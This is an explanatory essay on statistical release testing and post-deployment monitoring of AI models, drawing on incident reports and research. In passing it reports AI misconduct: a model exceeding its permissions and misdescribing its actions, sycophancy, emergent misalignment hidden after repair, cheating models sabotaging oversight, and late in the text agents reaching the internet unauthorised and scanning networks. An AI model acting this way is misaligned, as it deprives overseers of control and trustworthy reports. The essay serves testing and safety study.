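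Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts with queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers, which is false for attackers who adapt to the model.

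Another approach is to make failures more common, so that measuring their rate takes few trials. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training and use the difference to raise its failure rate. They then measure the higher rate and work back to the original one. With about 1,000 labelled outputs and a low-effort scan of unlabelled ones, they estimated rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct testing can take hundreds of thousands of trials.

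A method like this can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that the corrections for such failures can become so large that the estimate is useless, even though the altered model fails more often overall.

These forecasts help a developer decide what to fix before release, but they do not replace the 3/n limit. That limit holds for any pattern of failures, as long as the trials are independent and resemble real use. A forecast also depends on the pattern in the sample continuing beyond it, which the sample can't show.

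### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

Developers can often fix or prepare for failures they have found, so unknown failures may be a bigger worry. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the shop reviews 1,000 decisions and finds ten kinds of mistake that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next decision contains a new kind is about 1%.

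*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test that a developer can stop at any time. After each trial, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. With 95% confidence, all of these limits hold at once, so the developer can check the limit after every trial and stop once it is low enough.

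The method was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which people used AI programming agents. A language model had found failures in some of the sessions and sorted them into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Thirty trials without a failure would support a similar limit on the chance of any failure, but these agents kept failing in new ways. The true chance of a new kind of failure was about 15% at the start and fell slowly.

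A cheap automatic judge can do some of the labelling. In one variant, this reduced the trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but the test then needed 8,943 sessions to reach the same limit.

The limit covers only new kinds of failure, so it is useful only if the developer has dealt with the known ones. If the developer does that by retraining the model, the earlier sessions come from a version that no longer exists. Li and colleagues also note that their limit doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. If a failure can be rare enough to escape any test and there is no limit to the harm it can do, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm.

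### A model that OpenAI did not release

A release gate stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do without checking with the user, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

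OpenAI found these faults because it had tests for them. In 2025 it had used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, but now deceptive behaviour helped to stop a release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. Without the number of trials or the failure rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the difference was.

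Shelving the model kept these faults away from users but did not remove them. In fault-tolerance terms, the gate was a detector, and the reports of the decision do not describe a corrector. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says only that OpenAI was concentrating on safety and alignment before releasing this model or later ones. If OpenAI retrains the model, it will have to rerun even the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra passed, because the result will be a new version.

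A repair could also undo some of the model's improvements. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its permissions. A version that asks for permission more often might pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed but leave more tasks unfinished.

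## Why do tests miss regressions that nobody anticipated?

OpenAI could stop GPT-6.1 Astra because it had tests for the faults the model turned out to have. A regression is a change that makes a system worse at something it did acceptably before, and a gate can catch it only if some test measures that thing. Suppose a new version of the refund assistant decides the shop's test requests as well as the old one, but has started telling refused customers to ask their bank to reverse the payment. The gate checks the decisions but not the messages, so the new version passes, and the shop first learns of the change from its bank.

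Three incident reports, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, describe regressions that reached users after the companies had tested for them in several ways.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) mentions a user who said that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

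The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 2 points below a frank one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.8 points towards flattery. The frank reply still scores 1.2 points higher after any one change and 0.4 points higher after any two. After all three, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

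The fixed evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial measured thumbs up and down, among other things, and training had just rewarded the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in that trial.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's published rules for model behaviour also discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

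The interaction between the changes explains why nobody expected the harm, but not why the update passed testing. OpenAI needed to test only the combination of changes it meant to release, and it did. No developer can test every combination, since ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways. A sycophancy test on the release version would probably have caught the problem.

### Three bugs in the software around a model

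A system can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Between August and early September 2025, bugs in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of some answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three of them:

| Bug | Began | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers |
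| A wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed an old bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips | Late August | 4 to 12 September | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also test the system by hand, and small groups of users get each change first. These checks missed the damage users were reporting.

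The routing bug initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it had lowered the share of right answers on those requests from 80% to 60%, the overall share would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points. If two versions otherwise differ on 9% of requests, as in the shop's earlier comparison, a test would need to run both on the same 280,000 or so requests to detect that fall reliably. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The same drop in accuracy on those requests would have lowered the overall share by 3.2 points, which a test could detect with about 700 requests.

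Even a very large test misses a misconfigured server if it sends its requests straight to correctly configured ones. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like this one.

The average also understated what some users experienced. Once one message had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

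Anthropic says another reason its evaluations missed the damage is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Suppose a bug makes the refund assistant open the wrong order record in 10% of cases instead of 1%, but the assistant notices nine times out of ten and looks again. The share of decisions based on the wrong record then rises from 0.1% to 1%. A test that scores only the decisions has to detect a change of 0.9 points, while a count of wrong lookups would show a change of 9 points.

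The compiler bug had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

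The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so a successful rerun did not show that the bug was gone.

User complaints revealed the faults slowly. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In a status notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic dated the degradation of one model, Opus 4.1, to 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. The wrong chip setting kept corrupting answers from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

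### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Release | Fix or reversal | What tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
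| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | No fault |
| An instruction to write more briefly | 16 April | 20 April | No regression |

The first of these was a known trade-off. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed and told users why. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the decision.

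OpenAI made a comparable trade-off in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that OpenAI disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of its measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI published no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can see some of what got worse but not how much flattery the update removed. A better test would not have prevented the regression in either case, because the developer already knew about it.

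Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to it later. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to save time and money. Because of the caching bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

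The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a condition that is easy to leave out of a test. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One was running only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the version customers used. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

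The instruction to write briefly limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic reversed the change.

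Anthropic does not explain why the original tests missed the drop. They may not have included the kind of task on which performance fell, or they may have included too few tasks to distinguish a 3% drop from chance. Adding more tasks of the kinds already tested would help only in the second case.

### What a test added afterwards can catch

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after the GPT-4o incident, and Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters. That check should catch stray Thai characters if they appear again, whatever the cause, but it can't show whether requests reach the right servers.

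The next regression to surprise users will almost by definition be one the tests don't cover, since the gate would otherwise catch it first. Incident reports are therefore a biased sample, because they describe the regressions that got through and leave out those that tests stopped. They are good evidence of how tests fail but not of how often.

Some new tests cover more than the fault that prompted them. Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken installations of a model, and these might catch compiler bugs that nobody has encountered yet. A sycophancy test can also catch sycophancy from a different cause, but each of these tests still measures something a person chose.

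A stranger regression appeared at OpenAI after it had promised better tests. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No drop in test scores revealed the habit. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation.

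The cause was training an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet during training goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when the personality was off. They also increased in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality.

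A test suite can't check for every word that a model might start to overuse. Metaphors that mention goblins are mostly harmless, and OpenAI could hardly have been expected to count them before release.

### How much behaviour is still unseen?

The shop can't list behaviour it has never seen, but it can estimate how often such behaviour will occur. It can use the Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953. If 12 kinds of behaviour appear exactly once in 1,000 sampled conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation shows an unseen kind is 1.2%. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is about 120 a day with behaviour that wasn't in the sample.

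This works because exactly 12 of the 1,000 conversations show a kind of behaviour that occurs in none of the other 999. If the next conversation comes from the same source, the chance that it shows a new kind of behaviour should therefore be about 12 in 1,000. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate in the same way, for independent draws from a single distribution.

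The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n, where n is the sample size. For 1,000 conversations, that means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. The error is usually much smaller when few kinds are rare. If four other kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the typical error at √(12 + 2 × 4)/1,000, or about 0.45 percentage points, so the true chance is probably between 0.3% and 2.1%.

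Like the limits from a release test, the 1.2% applies only to the population the shop sampled. A new version may do things the old one never did, so the estimate is least useful when the shop wants to know whether an update will behave in unexpected ways.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the conversations. If they class replies only as polite or rude, they will probably find no kind that appears only once, and the estimate will be zero. Reviewers of the sycophantic GPT-4o who weren't looking for flattery might have put thousands of flattering replies under "friendly".

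A kind of behaviour that appears only once or twice isn't well understood either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate how much of a system's use involves kinds of behaviour seen fewer than a chosen number of times. The shop could use this to decide which requests to send to staff until it has more experience with them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The goblins spread from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT, but they were mostly harmless. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much more serious side effect in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the examples as 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security weaknesses.

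The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a behavior researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models, some on secure code and others on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, and that neither group showed the same effect. So neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code alone caused it. A developer who tested the harmful model only on programming would have found insecure code but no sign of its other harmful behavior.

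Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and it began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

The main test had 44 questions and could also miss problems. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

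These experiments do not show that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to do this much harm. Most of them used deliberately wrong answers generated by a model. Fine-tuning on data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training the insecure-code model on just 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely.

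Emergent misalignment is hard to measure, even now that researchers know about it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions, so the choice of questions affects the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies use about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes fewer than ten, and that the results also depend on which model acts as judge and where researchers set the threshold.

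They therefore built a 3,202-item test that separately measures eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so a gate based on a single misalignment score would not distinguish between very different faults.

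Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. A developer who repeated the test that first revealed the problem would have concluded that the repair had worked.

### Ablations, public builds and expert judgement

The incident reports propose several remedies, and the evidence for each is mostly a single case. One is ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time, and it can show which part does the harm. When Anthropic did this with its instructions, it found a 3% drop that weeks of earlier testing had missed. But it also used a broader set of evaluations at the same time, so we can't tell whether the ablations or the extra evaluations contributed more.

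Ablation works well when harm requires several lines together, because removing any one of them makes the harm disappear. Anthropic's instruction seems to have been one of these cases, since it did damage in combination with other changes to the instructions. If either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, ablation works badly. For example, if two instructions each make the refund assistant's messages too short to be useful, removing one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

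Like a gate with many tests, ablation also involves many comparisons, so it can raise false alarms. Anthropic saw the drop in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. This would have removed one of the two obstacles to finding the caching bug, the experiment on internal systems. The other obstacle, the display change, would have remained because it also hid the bug in most command-line sessions of the public version. Staff would still have had to recognise occasional forgetfulness as a bug rather than normal variation in the model's output.

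Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's only warning came from testers who sensed that something was off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The main advantage of human testers over a fixed test is that they can notice things that aren't on any list. OpenAI's employees also noticed immediately that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins.

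This is still weak evidence, because we know about the testers' doubts only from an update that went wrong. If testers have similar doubts about half of all updates, a developer that always acts on those doubts will block many good updates. OpenAI does not say how often its testers object. People are also unlikely to notice rare faults. A tester who has 50 conversations has about a one in three chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.8% of conversations, and may mistake it for an ordinary bad answer.

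Anthropic tried AI reviewers on the code changes that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewers flag harmless changes, and a reviewer that flagged every change would have flagged these too.

### Automatic comparison of two versions

Software can also compare two versions without a list of faults to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that works roughly like this:

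- Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
- A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers.
- Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".
- A language model checks each claim on 500 other prompts.

The method found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Whether more tables are a regression depends on what users want, so a person still has to judge each difference.

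*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with stricter statistics. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers on one topic and proposes a difference between the two model versions. Another model then uses that description to guess which version wrote each of a set of new answers. The method keeps only descriptions that significantly improve these guesses, after a correction for the number of attempts.

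Pope and colleagues first gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personalities. The method recovered the personality in every run, even though they looked only at prompts about other personalities. They then edited ten facts in Llama 3, including one about the capital of Albania. A standard test with yes-or-no questions showed almost no change, but the comparison showed that the edited model often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, described entertainers as political figures, and was more willing to justify harm.

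The differences such a method finds depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality, none of 135 proposed differences passed the statistical check. On prompts that asked the model to continue a text about a person or topic, about 10 of 50 passed, and these showed that the model's answers had become vaguer and less accurate. Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

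Kempf and colleagues planted a fault that their method did not find. The model they used had been trained to assume that every user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave it a chance to show this, and it never stated the assumption. The comparison showed only that the model's answers had become shorter and worse. The researchers conclude that such methods can complement other tests but are not ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

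Developers with access to a model's internal workings can look for changes that its answers don't show. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions assign to every possible next word. If the old refund assistant gives "refund" a 60% chance and "credit" 30%, and the new one gives them 50% and 40%, both will usually write "refund", but the probabilities show the change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares patterns of internal activity, which researchers must follow with other checks.

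Wang and colleagues found one such pattern, a "toxic persona", in every emergently misaligned model they examined. It sometimes predicted misalignment before their test questions revealed any. But they found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so it has the same limitation as a test added after an incident.

Comparing responses to a set of prompts would probably have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because the new tone appeared in ordinary conversations. But it would very likely have missed the caching bug, because a set of single prompts doesn't include a session that a user leaves for an hour and then resumes.

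## What can monitoring after release establish, and how soon?

Some faults appear only in use, as the bug in idle Claude Code sessions did, so the shop monitors the refund assistant after installing a version. Logs, complaints and rechecked decisions can show within hours that something has changed, but finding out whether more decisions are wrong usually takes longer.

### What the shop sees and what it has to infer

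| What the shop observes | Example | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Damage claims rise from 10% to 20% of requests | Whether the assistant handles the extra claims correctly |
| Outputs | The assistant refuses 45% of requests instead of 40% | Which refusals follow the policy |
| Actions | The assistant opens an order record, then pays | Whether the record justified the payment |
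| Complaints | 136 refused customers complain in a day | How many of them are right, and how many others stay silent |
| Later outcomes | The warehouse inspects a returned vase | The state of the vases that nobody returned |

Complaints are easy to count but are a biased measure of mistakes. Suppose the 400 daily mistakes consist of 200 wrongful refusals and 200 wrongful payments. If 30% of the wrongly refused customers complain, along with 2% of the 3,800 customers refused correctly, the shop receives 60 justified complaints and 76 unjustified ones. If wrongful payments doubled, the number of complaints would hardly change, because few people complain about receiving money they weren't owed.

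Surveys have a similar problem. A workshop participant expects people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Detailed records of an agent's work help, but they can mislead. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on traces, which record what an agent read, did and wrote. It distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. If a customer falsely writes that a manager has approved her refund, the trace may show that the assistant read this and then paid, but the message doesn't justify the payment. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of traces that are protected against later changes. An agent with access to its own logs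 might make such changes. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Waiting for the outcome

Comparing a system's outputs with later outcomes can settle questions that reading its logs can't. Epic, a hospital software company, sells a program that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the program's scores for 38,455 hospital stays with what happened to the patients.

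Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The program missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, at the alert threshold Wong and colleagues examined. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. A hospital that only counted alerts would have known that the program flagged 18% of stays, but not that most alerts were false or that two-thirds of sepsis cases went unflagged. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program by the time the study appeared.

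Outcomes also need careful interpretation, because a warning looks like a false alarm if it leads doctors to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis.

The system's own decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. The warehouse can inspect a vase only when the refund assistant accepts the return, so the shop never learns whether a refusal was wrong. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem, known as selective labels, together with a change in the mix of cases. On hospital records, their correction estimated a model's true performance more accurately than methods that dealt with only one of the two problems. It was designed for evaluation before release and relies on the recorded facts about each case to explain which outcomes are missing. If the assistant refuses every request of some type, the shop has no outcomes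 of that type to learn from.

### Estimating accuracy without checking decisions

Since outcomes arrive late and reviewers cost money, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data (inputs and outputs that nobody has marked as right or wrong). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's confidence in its answers. Suppose reviewers found 40 mistakes in 1,000 old decisions, and the assistant's confidence was below 70% in exactly 40 of the 1,000, though not necessarily the same 40. If confidence falls below 70% in 6% of next month's decisions, the method estimates an error rate of 6%.

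In tests on several labelled datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Even someone who knew everything about the old data and the new inputs could not calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data without an assumption that determines how often each answer is right for each input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model.

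The refund assistant shows why. Say it pays every customer who reports a cracked vase. Last month 1,000 customers did so, and 800 of the claims were valid. This month there are 2,000 such claims, worded much like the old ones:

| Reason for the extra 1,000 claims | Valid claims | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivered a bad batch of vases | 1,800 | 200 |
| Sales doubled, and the share of valid claims stayed the same | 1,600 | 400 |
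| Fraudsters are copying genuine messages | 800 | 1,200 |

The assistant receives the same messages, makes the same payments and has the same confidence in all three cases, but the number of wrong payments differs by a factor of six. The shop can find out which case it is in only from information outside these records.

Most methods assume something like the second row, where the mix of requests may change but the right answer for a given kind of request does not. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, changes from different sources can coincide, as when a scanner breaks during a Christmas rush and records the wrong delivery dates.

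Newer methods rely on other assumptions or need labels from somewhere else. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of right answers in the training data as its reference. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, which would be too coarse for a shop with an error rate of 4%. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate program to predict accuracy, but it must learn from datasets whose right answers are known. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's confidence separately for each type of answer, so that a common type doesn't distort the estimate for a rare one.

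Comparing several models does not solve the problem, because scores based on agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong (*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, 2026).

An alarm that reacts to unusual inputs measures changes in the requests, not in the error rate. Suppose the assistant gets 22% of damage claims wrong and 2% of everything else. If damage claims make up 10% of requests, its overall error rate is 4%. When Christmas brings many simple returns and damage claims fall to 5% of requests, the alarm would go off because the inputs have changed a lot, even though the error rate has dropped to 3%. Now suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant. At first customers send the same requests as before, so the alarm would not go off. The assistant answers with the same confidence,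 but every refund it approves for a return between day 15 and day 30 is wrong.

### A fault in 0.8% of the traffic

As with Anthropic's routing bug, a serious fault that affects few requests hardly changes the overall figures. Suppose 0.8% of the shop's requests go to a faulty server, where the assistant's error rate rises from 4% to 20%. The overall error rate becomes:

- 0.992 × 4% + 0.008 × 20% = 4.128%

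If the shop knows its normal error rate exactly, and accepts the same risks of error as in its release tests, it can calculate how many labelled decisions it needs to detect this rise. The variance of a single decision is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384, and the rise is 0.00128, so:

- labelled decisions needed = 7.85 × 0.0384 / 0.00128² ≈ 184,000

That is every decision the assistant makes in more than 18 days.

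If the shop looks at the faulty server alone, reviewing 30 decisions is enough. It could investigate if at least four are wrong, which would happen about 3% of the time with a normal server and about 88% of the time with the faulty one. The server handles 80 requests a day, so the shop could have its answer within hours.

The shop doesn't need to know in advance which server is faulty. If it has 125 servers with equal traffic, it can review 60 decisions from each and investigate any server with at least ten errors. This takes 7,500 reviews and has about a 79% chance of catching the faulty server, with less than a 2% chance of a false alarm on any of the others.

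But somebody has to think of dividing the decisions by server, and the fault might instead affect one product type, one language or one time of day. With 125 servers, 20 product types, 10 languages and 24 hours, there are 600,000 combinations, which is 60 times the number of requests the shop receives in a day. The shop can record all these details with each decision, so that it can later divide the data by whichever ones someone suspects. It should then check any pattern it finds on new decisions to rule out a false alarm.

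### Canary releases and rollback

When the shop installs a new version, it should examine that version's decisions. In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of traffic first. The shop might send it 5% of requests, or 500 a day, chosen at random. It should compare the results with the old version's decisions from the same day, because a difference from last week's decisions could be due to a seasonal change rather than a fault.

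If the new version raises the error rate from 4% to 8%, the shop needs about 230 labelled decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming it knows the old rate well. The canary supplies these on the first day. By then the new version has made about 20 more mistakes than the old one would have, compared with 400 more under a full release.

Sending only a small share of traffic to a new release limits the harm it can do, but also limits what the shop can find out. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 will probably not occur in the first 500. If customers take three weeks to dispute a refund, a one-day canary can't reveal a rise in disputes. Several of the faulty releases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports had been through small trials first.

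If the canary does badly, the shop can roll back to the previous version. Rollback works even when nobody understands the fault, as long as the new version caused it and the old one still runs. The old version may not run if the supplier has withdrawn its model, or if the new version has changed records in a way the old one can't read. Rollback also doesn't correct decisions that customers have already received.

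### Looking at the results every day

People running a canary release want to check the results often and stop as soon as they look bad, but an ordinary significance test assumes a single check. If both versions are equally good and the shop tests for a difference at the 5% level after every batch of decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. It approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

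Sequential tests allow repeated looks. One that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s can keep a running score for the new version:

- The score starts at 1.
- Each wrong decision doubles it, because a wrong decision is twice as likely at an error rate of 8% as at 4%.
- Each right decision multiplies it by 0.958, which is 92% divided by 96%.
- The shop rolls back when the score reaches 20.

If 5 of the first 20 decisions are wrong, the score is 2⁵ × 0.958¹⁵, or about 17. One more wrong decision takes it to about 34, and the shop rolls back.

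At an error rate of 4%, each decision multiplies the score by 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 on average, which is 1, so the average score stays at 1. If the score had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a shop that stopped when the score reached 20 would have an average score above 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the shop checks the score.

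At an error rate of 8%, the score reaches 20 after about 200 decisions on average, and at 20% after about 30. At 5% the score tends to fall, so the shop may never notice that the error rate has risen. The shop can design the test to detect smaller changes, but would then have to review more decisions. The test also depends on accurate reviewers and roughly independent decisions.

Wald's test suits a new version that may be faulty from its first day. If the assistant works well for 1,000 reviewed decisions and then gets worse, the score will have fallen so low that it needs about another 1,000 decisions to recover. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then reacts quickly to a later fault, but the 5% limit no longer applies. A false alarm will eventually occur, and the shop can choose only the average time until it does.

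### Nine days and 84 days

All these calculations assume that somebody examines the evidence and understands it. OpenAI took much longer to recognise what its agents had done to two outside organisations in summer 2026. The agents entered real systems during internal evaluations, so neither case involved a released product.

The first case was the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. Three alerts followed:

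| Date | What set off the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to an evaluation, which on-call staff said did not have to stop |
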